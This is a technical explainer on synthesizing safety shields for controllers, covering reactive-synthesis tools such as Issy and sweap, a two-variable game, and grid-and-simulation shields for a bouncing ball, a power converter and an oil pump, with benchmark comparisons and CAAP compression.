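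The simple lemmas require some linear expression to fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step. Over the reals some condition like this is necessary, because a number that starts at 1 and falls by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 never reaches 0. But no fixed ε works for the two-variable game. A simple lemma about x with ε = 1/100 proves that states below 10 with y ≤ −1/100 are lost, but it does not cover states where x falls more slowly. The lemma above covers all of these too, because its step refers to y itself. Acceleration therefore ends the computation only if the tool can construct a suitable lemma.

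### Predicates and refinement

Predicate abstraction keeps only the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the state. With the predicates x ≥ 0, x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0, the safe states of the two-variable game fall into four groups.

| Group | Without a reset, may lead to | With a reset, leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 10, y < 0 | the same group, or x < 0 | no reset possible |
| 0 ≤ x < 10, y ≥ 0 | the same group, or x ≥ 10 with y ≥ 0 | no reset possible |
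| x ≥ 10, y < 0 | the same group, 0 ≤ x < 10 with y < 0, or x < 0 | x ≥ 10, y ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ 10, y ≥ 0 | the same group | the same group |

The finite algorithm removes the first group in its first round and nothing in its second. The remaining states are exactly the winning region, even over the reals. The algorithm avoids the infinitely many rounds because the abstraction records only that a state might reach the wall, not how long it takes.

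Someone has to supply the predicate y ≥ 0, because the rules of the game compare only x with constants. With just the two predicates about x, any state with x between 0 and 10 might lead to x < 0, so the algorithm keeps only x ≥ 10. This is sound, but it excludes harmless states such as (5, 1).

Tools look for missing predicates with counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Solve the finite game. If the controller wins, stop, because a conservative abstraction makes its strategy valid in the real game.
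2. Otherwise, replay the environment's winning strategy in the real game. If it works there too, the specification is unrealizable.
3. If the replay fails, find a predicate that rules out the false step, and start again.

From (5, 1), the environment's abstract strategy lets x drop below 0 at once, while in the real game x rises to 6. The predicate x + y ≥ 0 rules out this false step but not a false drop one step later. Ruling out that drop requires x + 2y ≥ 0, the next requires x + 3y ≥ 0, and so on, so the refinement never ends, just like the original algorithm. The predicate y ≥ 0 would end the refinement immediately, but a single false step gives no reason to choose it.

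Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2025), in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas*, describe the same kind of enumeration for an elevator that must keep reaching whatever floor its passengers request. The abstraction records whether the elevator is below, at or above the target, so its environment can keep the elevator below the target forever even as it keeps going up. Ordinary refinement would add a predicate for a distance of 1, then 2, and so on. Their tool, sweap, instead extracts the loop "while below the target, go up one floor", uses a termination checker to prove that it ends, and adds that fact to the abstraction. After doing the same for the downward loop, it finds a controller.

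The tool also reduces the computation that many predicates require. The predicates x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 cut the number line into four intervals, which two Boolean variables are enough to label. With this encoding, the computation needed to build the abstraction grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the number of predicates, and the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially instead of doubly exponentially. The intervals also let the tool add in advance the general fact that an expression that keeps falling, without rising in between, must reach a lower interval.

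Reaching a floor is not a safety property, but the same reasoning applies to proving that no shield exists, which requires showing that the environment can eventually force a violation. Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026) found that the standard abstraction in *sweap* could make such a proof impossible, because the environment had to report correctly at every step which predicates held, and that could require unbounded counting. In their example, the controller can raise and lower an integer x for any number of steps, but must eventually proceed with x ≥ 0. The environment may then add any integer, and the controller must always keep x below 10. The environment can win by adding 10, but under the standard abstraction it had to keep track of x until then. A new dual mode has the controller report the predicates instead, so the environment can win with a finite strategy.

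### Guessing the region and checking it

One can also skip the rounds and guess the answer, a set G. It is enough to check that G ⊆ CPre(G), which takes a single application of CPre. This condition means that the controller always has an action that stays in G. G is thus like an inductive invariant, except that some actions may lead out of it.

For the two-variable game, a reasonable template is

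x ≥ 0 and (x ≥ a or y ≥ b)

with unknown numbers a and b. The check succeeds exactly when a ≥ 10 and b ≥ 0. If a were smaller, G would contain states below 10 that are heading for the wall at any speed. If b were negative, it would contain (0, b). A solver that returns a = 10 and b = 0 has found the winning region, but a = 50 and b = 3 passes the same test. A shield built from those numbers is sound and forces a reset much earlier than necessary. To get a permissive shield, the solver must look for the largest set that passes.

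The template must also have the right shape. The winning region here is L-shaped, so a tool restricted to single convex polyhedra can't express it. Such a tool could still find the set x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, but a shield built from that set would never let the vehicle approach the wall, even from a kilometre away. Heim and Dimitrova (2023) describe an earlier approach in which the user supplies the templates, and note that these can be quite complex even for small games.

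Invariants can help even when they don't solve the whole game. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) uses solvers to look for invariants of parts of the specification before the game starts. One specification sets x to 0 and y to a positive number, lets each later step add either 1 or y to x, and requires x to eventually fall to −10,000. The invariant "x ≥ −9,999 and y ≥ 1" shows that this can't happen. The method can then prune that part of the game, which the ordinary rounds might otherwise search forever.

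### What the tools solve

The Issy paper measured how much the choice of acceleration matters. Each run had one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and 20 minutes to decide whether a specification was realizable. Geometric acceleration solved 89 of 95 games, and the 2023 method solved 62. On 102 temporal-logic specifications, geometric acceleration solved 62 and the 2023 method solved 36. Simplifying the specifications first raised the count for geometric acceleration to 73. Producing a controller was harder than deciding that one exists. Of 130 problems shown to be realizable using geometric acceleration, Heim and Dimitrova obtained C programs for 106.

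Their 2026 comparison used 239 problems from the literature, with 6 gigabytes of memory. The new method solved 195, standard Issy 191, and Issy without acceleration 113, so on existing problems acceleration itself helped far more than the latest improvement to it. MuVal, which solves the game as a system of constraints, solved 84. The abstraction tools Syntheos and sweap could not accept every problem. Syntheos solved 47 of the 180 it could accept, and sweap solved 20 of 206.

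A few months later, Azzopardi and colleagues reported the opposite ranking. They compared a new version of sweap with Issy on 266 integer problems, allowing four cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and 10 minutes per problem. Both tools had to produce a controller for each realizable problem.

| Format of the problems | Realizable problems | Solved by Issy | Solved by sweap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issy's own format | 89 | 42 | 70 |
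| Reactive program games | 66 | 52 | 57 |
| Temporal Stream Logic | 45 | 32 | 38 |

Of the 66 unrealizable problems, sweap solved 58 and Issy solved 50, although sweap also had to produce the environment's winning strategy, while Issy only had to give a verdict. Each sweap result is the better of two runs, one standard and one dual.

Memory explains part of the reversal. The new sweap needs at least 40 gigabytes with its default settings, and Heim and Dimitrova had given the older version 6 gigabytes. They had also translated problems automatically into the older version's format, which had no unbounded inputs, so the translations had to imitate them over several steps. Issy is therefore the safer choice on a small machine, while sweap is better at producing controllers for integer problems when memory is plentiful. Only Issy is an option for the two-variable game over the reals, because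 sweap doesn't yet handle real numbers.

### A region or a single strategy

A tool can score on these benchmarks by returning a verdict or one working controller. A permissive shield needs the full winning region, which only some of the tools compute.

| Tool | Method | Handles unbounded loops | What it computes for a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSys | ordinary rounds on formulas | no | the winning region, if the rounds end |
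| Issy | rounds with acceleration | yes | the winning region, then one C program |
| sweap | predicate abstraction | yes | one strategy, for the controller or the environment |
| Raboniel | predicate abstraction | no | one Python program |
| MuVal | constraint solving | yes | a yes-or-no answer |

For safety games, the procedure behind Issy computes the whole region and then writes a program that always picks some transition inside it. A shield builder would keep the region and allow every such transition. At run time, the shield would check an action by putting the next state into the formula for the region. In the two-variable game, leaving y unchanged at (15, −3) leads to (12, −3), which satisfies the formula, so the shield allows it. At (12, −3), the same action leads to (9, −3), which doesn't satisfy the formula, so the shield resets y.

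A single winning strategy is a poor substitute for the winning region. "Set y to 0 whenever x ≥ 10" wins the game, but a shield that enforced it would stop the vehicle wherever it was. The finite games inside sweap also have winning regions, but sweap passes each game to an external synthesizer that returns only one strategy.

A single strategy is still useful for replacing an action that the shield has blocked. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) computes Skolem functions, which calculate one good output for every input when such outputs exist, so that no solver has to run inside the controller. In the paper's example, if an input is below 2, the next output must be greater than 1, and if an input is 2 or more, the current output must not exceed that input. Always answering 2 satisfies both rules.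 But if the input is 50 and the previous one was at least 2, any output up to 50 is acceptable. A permissive shield would allow all of these and use the function only to replace outputs above 50.

Issy and sweap both require a formula in linear arithmetic for the plant's next state, and a simulator or a nonlinear differential equation doesn't provide one.

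## A bouncing ball: a shield from a grid and simulation

Without such a formula, one can still run the finite algorithm on a grid of cells after working out which cells can follow each cell. Brorholt and colleagues compared a slow way of doing this that gives a guarantee with a faster way that doesn't, using a ball that a player has to keep bouncing.

### The ball

The state of the ball is its height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, which is positive when the ball rises. The ball starts at rest at a height between 7 and 10 metres. In the air, v changes at the rate −9.81 and p changes at the rate v. At each bounce, v changes sign and loses a random 3 to 15% of its size.

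Ten times a second, the player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and isn't falling faster than 4 metres per second. A hit sends a falling ball down at exactly 4 metres per second. It sends a ball rising at speed v down at a random speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4, so a ball rising at 3 metres per second leaves at 6.7 to 7. The shield must keep the ball from going dead, which means being within a centimetre of the ground and moving no faster than 1 metre per second.

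The player can lose control long before the ball is dead. A bounce that keeps 85% of the speed keeps only 72% of the energy, so a ball that falls from 7 metres may rise to just 5.06 metres after one bounce and 3.65 after two, which is too low for any hit to reach it from then on. Each hit also carries a one-point penalty, so the player should hit as rarely as possible. Brorholt and colleagues first trained a learning program with a penalty of 1,000 points for a dead ball. It used about 48 hits in 120 seconds, but its strategy was still unsafe.

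### From states to cells

The grid cuts each axis into intervals of equal width, so each cell is a small square of heights and velocities, and every state lies in exactly one cell. The game on cells follows this rule:

C leads to C′ under action a if some state in C can move to some state in C′ under a.

One such pair of states is enough, even an untypical one. The finite algorithm then runs as before, starting from the cells that contain no dead state. With cells 0.02 wide, the grid has 900,000 cells, and only about 100 contain a dead state. Removing these leads the algorithm to remove a much larger area. The shield allows both actions in most of the remaining cells and forces a hit only in a small area above 4 metres.

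By the soundness theorem, if a strategy is safe in the game on cells, then giving each state the actions allowed in its cell is safe for the original system. Suppose the ball is in a surviving cell and the player takes an allowed action. Wherever the ball goes, the abstraction includes a transition from its old cell to its new one. The algorithm allows an action only if all the successor cells in the abstraction survive, so the ball is in a surviving cell again and the argument repeats. The proof therefore needs a conservative abstraction, which must include every transition between cells that can occur but may also include extra ones.

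The guarantee applies only at the moments of decision. Brorholt (2022) points out in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, the master's thesis in which the method began, that the ball may pass through a removed cell between two decisions as long as it isn't in one at the next decision. This is harmless here because a ball with too little energy can't recover, so a later check will detect that it is dead. If even a brief violation matters, as with a voltage spike, the model has to record it in the state.

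A grid also makes the plant look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the cells are 1 wide on both axes, the ball starts at rest at 7 metres, and the player doesn't hit it. After 0.1 seconds the ball is at 6.95 metres, in a cell that covers heights from 6 to 7. The game keeps only the cell, so the environment may continue from any state in it, such as 6 metres and almost at rest. The next three steps can lead in the same way to 5.95, 4.95 and 3.95 metres. After 0.4 seconds, the ball in the game is below 4 metres and barely moving, and the player has lost. The real ball takes 0.78 seconds to fall to 4 metres, is then moving at 7.7 metres per second, and keeps most of its energy when it bounces. Narrower cells reduce this false loss of energy at each step. If the cells are too wide, the algorithm finds no safe action even at the start.

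### Why the transitions are hard to compute

For one pair of cells and one action, the rule is a question about infinitely many states. In free flight, a ball that starts at height p with velocity v has this state after t seconds:

F(p, v, t) = (p + vt − 4.905t², v − 9.81t)

If the player doesn't hit and the ball bounces at most once in 0.1 seconds, C leads to C′ exactly when one of two statements holds:

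- There is a state (p, v) in C with F(p, v, 0.1) in C′.
- There are a state (p, v) in C, a time t of at most 0.1, an impact velocity u and a factor β between 0.85 and 0.97 such that F(p, v, t) = (0, u) and F(0, −βu, 0.1 − t) lies in C′.

The second statement describes a ball that reaches the ground after t seconds, keeps the fraction β of its speed, and flies on for the rest of the period. Both statements contain only polynomials, so a classical algorithm by Alfred Tarski can decide them. But Brorholt and colleagues note that deciding such formulas may take doubly exponential time, and that the problem becomes undecidable when the formulas include trigonometric functions. Describing a vehicle that steers requires these functions, because the vehicle's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading.

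Eliminating the quantifiers proved impractical even for the ball. Brorholt succeeded for free flight, but when a bounce was possible, neither hand calculation nor the algebra program Maple gave a usable answer. Maple's intermediate results ran to hundreds of lines.

### Over-approximating with reachability analysis

A method stays sound if it records extra transitions, so it doesn't need to find the exact set. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The method computes the smallest upright box that contains every possible next state of a cell, and records a transition to each cell that the box touches. In free flight, a square cell of width w becomes a slightly slanted parallelogram, because faster points travel further. Its box measures 1.1w in height and w in velocity,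 so it adds few false transitions.

A single box is useless when some states in a cell reach the ground just before the 0.1 seconds are over and others just after. The ball ends up close to the ground in every case, but its velocity is about +9 if it has bounced and about −10 if it hasn't. A box around both outcomes also contains a ball at rest on the ground, which is dead. To avoid this, a method has to treat the states with and without a bounce separately.

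Brorholt and colleagues used JuliaReach, a tool that follows sets of states forward in small time steps and returns sets that contain every reachable state. They replaced each random quantity with the range of its possible values. They needed 100 time steps per 0.1-second period for a precise enough result, and they had to repeat the calculation for every cell and both actions. At a cell width of 0.01, this took 41 hours and 5 minutes, or about a fiftieth of a second for each combination of cell and action. The resulting shield is safe by construction.

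With time steps twice as long, the computation took 24.5 hours and found no safe action at the start. At a cell width of 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy exists. These failures don't show that the ball is uncontrollable, because the grid and the reachability tool both add behaviour that the real ball doesn't have, and together they added too much for a proof of safety. The ball is a favourable case for this approach because its motion between bounces follows linear differential equations, which reachability analysis handles comparatively fast.

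### Simulating from points in each cell

The fast alternative places a grid of evenly spaced points in a cell, with n points along each dimension, simulates 0.1 seconds from each point, and records the cells where the simulations end. In two dimensions, n = 4 means 16 simulations per cell and action. Brorholt and colleagues call this the barbaric method, a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. The method needs only a simulator, so it works for plants whose equations no solver can handle.

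| Cell width | Method | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | simulation, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | testing found an unsafe run |
| 0.02 | simulation, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | simulation, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | simulation, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | simulation, n = 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | simulation, n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run found |
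| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no safe action at the start |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

At width 0.01 with n = 4, simulation was about 130 times faster than JuliaReach. The two shields were largely the same, though the one from JuliaReach was slightly more conservative.

Simulation is faster, but the theorem no longer applies. Simulation finds only transitions that exist, but it can miss some, and Peper and colleagues list missing transitions among the typical errors that make an abstraction unsound. With n = 2, for example, the four points can land in at most four cells, while the slanted parallelogram from free flight can overlap five. If the fifth cell is one from which the ball is lost, the shield may allow an action that leads there. A sampling method can come with a certificate that bounds the probability of missed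 transitions, which matters most for plants with unknown dynamics.

To measure how often the method misses a transition, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states, took a random action in each, and checked whether the recorded transitions included the one that occurred. With n = 3 and cells up to 1 wide, the recorded transitions included it in more than 99% of cases. Adding points helped more than narrowing the cells. This average over random states is encouraging but is weak evidence of safety, because a missed transition matters only if it changes which actions the shield allows. In a more direct test in the thesis, going from 16 to 256 points per cell changed the allowed actions in 88 of 520,000 cells and made the shield stricter.

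The paper suggests that a small error of this kind often does no harm because the grid is already too cautious. The two errors do have opposite effects, but the grid is not guaranteed to be most cautious where the simulation misses something.

Randomness needs separate treatment, since one simulation shows only one outcome. The method can treat the random quantity as an extra dimension and sample it at evenly spaced points, or simulate only its worst value. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues used the bounce that loses most speed. This assumes that a livelier bounce never hurts the player, which is plausible but not obvious, because timing matters as well as energy. The border of the safe area in the thesis looks like a staircase, with steps as long as the distance the ball covers between two decisions. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *Uppaal Coshy*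 for models in the Uppaal verification tool, where a program can't easily tell which value is worst. Their tool draws random outcomes and repeats each simulation as often as the user asks, and they warn that it may miss rare behaviour.

The grid also has to be bounded, although a ball can in principle go ever higher and faster. The thesis allowed both actions outside the grid, which is reasonable because high speeds don't endanger the ball. On a plant where high speeds are dangerous, this would be a serious mistake. In *Uppaal Coshy*, the user can declare everything outside the grid safe or unsafe, or let the tool decide from samples. If leaving the grid counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

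### What a million safe runs show

Brorholt and colleagues tested each sampled shield by having it correct an agent that picks actions at random. For every ball shield except the one with n = 2 at width 0.02, they found no violation in a million runs. They report a 99% confidence interval of 99.9999% to 100% for the probability that a run is safe.

If each run fails with probability q, then N runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^N. The usual two-sided 99% interval contains every q for which this probability is at least 0.005, so q can be as high as about 5.3/N. A million safe runs support a lower limit of about 99.9995% on the probability that a run is safe. The paper gives this figure for its other plants. By the same formula, its 99.9999% figure for the ball would require about five million safe runs. *Uppaal Coshy* used 10,000 runs, which cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 0.053%.

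Even 99.9995% safety could mean one or two dead balls in a year of continuous play. A run of 1,200 decisions lasts 120 seconds, so a year contains 262,800 runs, and about 1.4 of them would fail at a rate of 5.3 failures per million runs. The true failure rate could be zero, but the test can't confirm that.

A more serious limitation is that the interval applies only to the agent tested. A shield should be safe whatever the controller does, and another controller may regularly reach a gap that a random agent almost never finds. The paper uses a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger by itself and would then hardly test the shield. That reason is valid, but here the danger comes from not hitting the ball. An agent that hits at about half of its opportunities keeps adding energy, so the ball probably spends little time near the border where the shield has to act.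 A program trained to use few hits has a strong incentive to stay near that border.

The thesis used a more demanding agent, the "layabout", which never hits the ball. The shield therefore made every hit, about 69 per run, and the ball never stopped bouncing in the tests. This covers the border better but still tests only one strategy with random bounces, whereas a shield that is safe by construction covers all strategies and all bounces in the model.

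### A car, a power converter and an oil pump

Brorholt and colleagues also built sampled shields for three more practical plants, two of them from industry.

- **Cruise control.** A car follows another as closely as possible without crashing. Both can accelerate, keep their speed or decelerate. If the controlled car is standing still and the one in front is very close or reversing fast, the shield makes it reverse too.
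- **DC-DC converter.** A circuit raises 10 volts to 15. The output must stay within half a volt of 15, with as little switching as possible.
- **Oil pump.** A pump fills a container from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations. The volume must stay between two limits. Once off, the pump has to stay off for two seconds, so the shield must look ahead before it allows the pump to stop.

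The table gives the time to compute each shield. "None" means that the algorithm found no safe action at the start.

| Plant | Cell width | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | none | not reported | not reported |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 min 16 s | 23 min 3 s | 35 min 55 s |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 41 s | none | none |
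| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 min 43 s | 8 min 59 s | 18 min 11 s |
| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7 million | 15 min 48 s | 38 min 26 s | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | none | not reported | not reported |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min 15 s | 1 h 37 min | 5 h 23 min |

Testing found no unsafe run under any of the shields that exist. The oil pump took longest because it has the most dimensions, but its time of 5 hours and 23 minutes is still far less than JuliaReach needed for the ball.

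On all three plants, a coarse grid can fail where a finer one works. For the converter at width 0.05, two points per dimension gave a shield that passed its test, while three or four gave none. Simulation records only real transitions, and additional transitions can only help the environment, so if the start is lost with the transitions found at n = 3, it is also lost with the complete set. The shield from n = 2 therefore exists only because the simulation missed transitions that would have ruled it out. It may well be safe, since the grid overestimates the danger, but the soundness theorem doesn't guarantee it. A user who had tried only n = 2 would have seen the computation finish quickly and the shield pass its test, with no sign that any transitions were missing.

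### Shielding during or after training

These experiments also compared pre-shields with post-shields. In the thesis, a program that learned to play under the shield needed 37 or 38 hits to keep the ball bouncing for 120 seconds. Programs that learned without the shield and were given it only afterwards needed between 62 and 69, hardly better than the layabout. A program trained with a penalty of only 10 points for a dead ball had learned never to hit, so the shield made all its hits. The shield steps in only at the last safe moment, which is often a poor time to hit.

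In the cruise control problem, a post-shield sometimes has several safe actions to choose from when it overrides the controller. Brorholt and colleagues tested whether choosing better among them would make up for the lack of training under the shield. They measured the accumulated distance to the car in front, where lower is better. Random choice gave 11,371, choosing actions to reduce the distance gave 10,768, and choosing them to reduce later interventions gave 11,791. A pre-shielded agent, which trains under the shield, achieved 6,912, so introducing the shield before training mattered far more than how the shield chose replacement actions.

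Without a shield, larger penalties reduced the number of violations but didn't guarantee safety, and agents with small penalties achieved the lowest costs partly by being unsafe. The advantage of pre-shielding comes with a risk if the shield is sampled, because a learner that optimizes under it may come to depend on actions that the shield allows by mistake. The paper evaluated its trained agents on 1,000 runs for each of ten training sessions, far fewer than the million runs with random actions.

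### How the grid grows

Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2 to the power of the dimension. The ball's state has two dimensions, so reducing the width from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the number of cells from 900,000 to 3.6 million. The cruise control's state has three, so reducing the width from 1 to 0.5 raised the number from 190,000 to 1.5 million. Computation time can grow faster than the number of cells. For the ball with n = 4, it rose more than eightfold while the number of cells quadrupled.

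With 100 cells per axis, a grid has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, 100 million in four and 10^12 in six. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that storing one number for each point of such a six-dimensional grid takes several terabytes. A robot arm needs at least a position and a velocity for every joint, so an arm with three joints has at least six dimensions.

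Simulation multiplies the computation again, because each cell needs n^k points in k dimensions. In six dimensions, n = 4 means 4,096 simulations per cell and action. At about 10 microseconds per simulation, as in the ball experiment, a six-dimensional grid with two actions would take around 2,600 years on the same computer. Sampling makes each transition quick to estimate, but the total computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

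One remedy is to leave variables out of the grid. The ball's player has a clock that measures the time to the next decision, but it is always 0 when the player chooses, so *Uppaal Coshy* can ignore it. The paper warns that omitting a variable that affects safety can make the shield unsound. The tool also allows a different cell width for each variable, which helps if only some need precision.

A cleverer division into cells can't remove the growth altogether. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats an abstraction as lossy compression, which stores infinitely many trajectories in finitely many cells. It builds on a theorem that N cells in k dimensions can't bring the average squared error below a constant times N^(−2/k). Once an abstraction reaches this limit, halving the typical error takes about 2^k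 times as many cells, the same factor as for a uniform grid. The constant depends on how complicated the plant's behaviour is.

Their result covers deterministic systems without a controller and measures accuracy on average over the whole state space. A shield needs precision only near the border of the safe area, because deep inside it all actions are allowed and a rough description is enough. Most neighbouring cells in the ball's shield allow the same actions, so better coordinates or a decision tree can describe nearly the same shield with far fewer pieces.

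## Changing coordinates and compressing the grid

Grid cells have horizontal and vertical sides, but the border between safe and lost states rarely does. The bouncing ball, for example, is lost once it has too little energy to climb back to 4 metres. In terms of height p and velocity v, this is the case below the parabola

p = 4 − v²/19.62

The finite algorithm treats a cell as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, so it removes every cell that the curve passes through, and then the cells from which a removed cell can't be avoided. A finer grid narrows the strip of safe states that are wrongly removed, but needs more cells.

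### A plant that no square grid can handle

Sometimes narrower cells don't help. Suppose a point circles the origin by 10 degrees in each step and must stay within distance 1 of it. Its distance never changes, so it needs no control. Yet the finite algorithm removes every cell in a grid of squares, however small the squares are, even if it knows all the transitions exactly.

To see why, let U be the region covered by the surviving cells. Every cell that can follow a surviving cell must survive too, so turning U by 10 degrees gives a set that lies inside U. Turning doesn't change the area, so the turned set must fill U. The sides of U are horizontal and vertical and those of the turned set are tilted by 10 degrees, so the two can match only if U is empty.

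Polar coordinates remove this problem because the cells are pieces of rings around the origin. A point never leaves its ring, so every ring within distance 1 survives, and a single ring would be enough.

### Carrying the game across

Brorholt and colleagues showed in 2024 that a change of coordinates can drastically reduce the time needed to synthesize a shield. The plant stays as it is, and only the grid moves. If f is the function that converts a state to the new coordinates, the rule for transitions becomes:

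C leads to C′ under action a if some state s with f(s) in C can move under a to some state s′ with f(s′) in C′.

The actions need no translation, because the controller still applies them to the real plant. To estimate the transitions by simulation, the method takes sample points in a cell of the new grid, converts each one back to an ordinary state, simulates until the next decision, and converts the result to the new coordinates. The finished shield needs only f, which it uses to convert the current state before looking up the cell.

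Converting back is simple if f is one-to-one. If it isn't, a point in the new coordinates represents several states, and the rule covers all of them. For the circling point, one could keep only the distance r and drop the angle. Each cell would then be a whole ring, and a simulation from one angle would apply to the others only if the plant behaved the same way at every angle. An obstacle at one spot on a ring would make the whole ring count as unsafe, and the grid would need the angle again.

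The soundness proof for the ordinary grid also applies here, as long as a cell is initially marked safe only if every state that f maps into it is safe. Beyond that, the proof only requires that whenever an action can take the plant from s to s′, the abstraction has a transition for that action from the cell of f(s) to the cell of f(s′). The abstraction includes these transitions by definition, whether or not f is continuous or one-to-one. If the set of transitions is complete, a badly chosen f can make the shield too restrictive or empty, but it can't make the shield unsafe.

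### The ball in energy coordinates

For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues replaced the height with the mechanical energy per kilogram:

e = 9.81p + v²/2

This map is one-to-one because e and v determine the height. In the new coordinates, the parabola becomes the straight line e = 39.24. The motion is also simpler, because energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it.

The second change probably matters more than the first. On a coarse grid of height and velocity, the ball could falsely lose height at every step. On the energy grid, the ball stays in the same row while it is in the air. It can falsely lose energy only at a bounce or a hit, and the false loss is less than one row, which is 4 units of energy or 41 centimetres of height.

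| Grid for the ball | Cells | Synthesis time | Pieces after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| height and velocity | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| energy and velocity | 1,300 | 5 s | 79 |

Half the cells in each row of the table belong to the state in which the ball has already stopped, and the algorithm removes those immediately. The energy grid is so coarse that its shield may force some hits earlier than necessary. The grid also contains points that correspond to no real state. For example, an energy of 10 at a speed of 10 metres per second would put the ball 4 metres underground. Simulating from such points wastes computation, but any false transitions they add can only make the shield stricter.

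The user has to find the transformation and, for simulation, a way to convert back to the original coordinates. In the three case studies of the 2024 work, transformed grids outperformed ordinary ones by several orders of magnitude. Two of the transformations drew on knowledge of the plant, and the third had to be engineered without it. The obvious starting point is a conserved quantity or a symmetry. If neither is available, a rough shield may reveal the shape of the border. If the border roughly follows a curve y = q(x), replacing y with z = y − q(x) makes it roughly horizontal, and y = z + q(x) converts back. This straightens the border but not necessarily the motion, so the states in one cell may still spread into neighbouring cells from step to step.

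### Uppaal Coshy

Uppaal Coshy automates the grid-and-simulation method and accepts any Uppaal model. Such a model consists of components that move between named locations, and may include differential equations, random choices and calls to C code. The earlier version of the method needed a fixed time between decisions, whereas Coshy simulates until the controller next has a choice. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrated this with a player who waits a random 0.05 to 0.1 seconds between decisions, and obtained a slightly different shield.

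A single query starts the synthesis and specifies what must always hold, along with each variable's lower bound, upper bound and number of cells. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, the cells must all have equal size. For a transformed grid, the user adds the new variables to the model, writes the conversions as functions, and calls them just before and just after each decision.

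Coshy also uses sampling to decide which cells are safe at the start. It accepts a cell if the requirement holds at every sample point, so it could miss a small unsafe part of the cell. The check is exact for the ball because "stopped" is a location in the model and each cell belongs to only one location.

In their demonstration, Brorholt and colleagues first trained a strategy to use as few hits as possible, with no regard for safety. It never hit the ball, and all 10,000 test runs failed. They then synthesized the shield, compressed it with a separate program, CAAP, and loaded the result back into Uppaal. A new strategy trained under the compressed shield averaged 34.6 hits in 120 seconds and did not fail in any of 10,000 runs.

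### How CAAP merges cells

CAAP merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangles, called regions. On a two-dimensional grid, it works like this:

1. Start a region at the lowest cell that doesn't yet belong to a finished region.
2. Choose a direction at random, right or up, and extend the region by one column or row.
3. If the region now mixes cells with different allowed actions, or overlaps a finished region, undo the extension and rule out that direction.
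4. When both directions are ruled out, the region is finished. Go back to step 1 until the regions cover the whole grid.

Suppose a shield has 18 cells, some of which force a hit while the others allow both actions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | both | both | both | both | both | both |
| Row 2 | hit | hit | both | both | hit | hit |
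| Row 1 | hit | hit | both | both | hit | hit |

The first region starts in the bottom left corner and grows to column 2 and row 2, forming a block of four "hit" cells. Any further step would include a "both" cell. The second region starts in column 3 and grows to cover columns 3 and 4 in all three rows. The third is the block of four "hit" cells on the right. Two pairs of cells remain in the top row, and they can't be merged because the second region covers the cells between them.

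CAAP reduces the 18 cells to five regions. Keeping the top row whole would have left four, but CAAP never revises a finished region, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest number.

Searching a list of regions would be slow while the controller is running, so a second step builds a decision tree. This step repeatedly picks a test, such as "is the column below 3?", that cuts through few regions and divides the rest about evenly. In the example, that first test separates the left block and the cells above it from everything else, and at most three tests are needed to find the allowed actions. On larger shields, some tests cut through regions, so the tree may have more leaves than there were regions.

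CAAP can then run again with the leaves of the tree as its starting pieces. These have different sizes, so a third rule applies: an extension must not cut a piece and leave a remainder that isn't a rectangle. If an extension would do this, CAAP tries to extend further in the same direction until the region covers the cut pieces. Brorholt and colleagues found that the first pass achieves most of the reduction and that the size usually stops changing after a few more passes.

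### Smaller storage, same synthesis time

The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so CAAP affects neither safety nor permissiveness. It does make shields much smaller.

| Model | Cells | Synthesis time | Regions | Compression time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Power converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
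| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The number of pieces falls by a factor of about 480 for the ball, 240 for the converter, 670 for the random walk and 7 for the tank. The factor for the ball is inflated because half of its cells are the stopped states, which all look alike. Brorholt and colleagues consider the reduction crucial for embedded devices, which have little memory.

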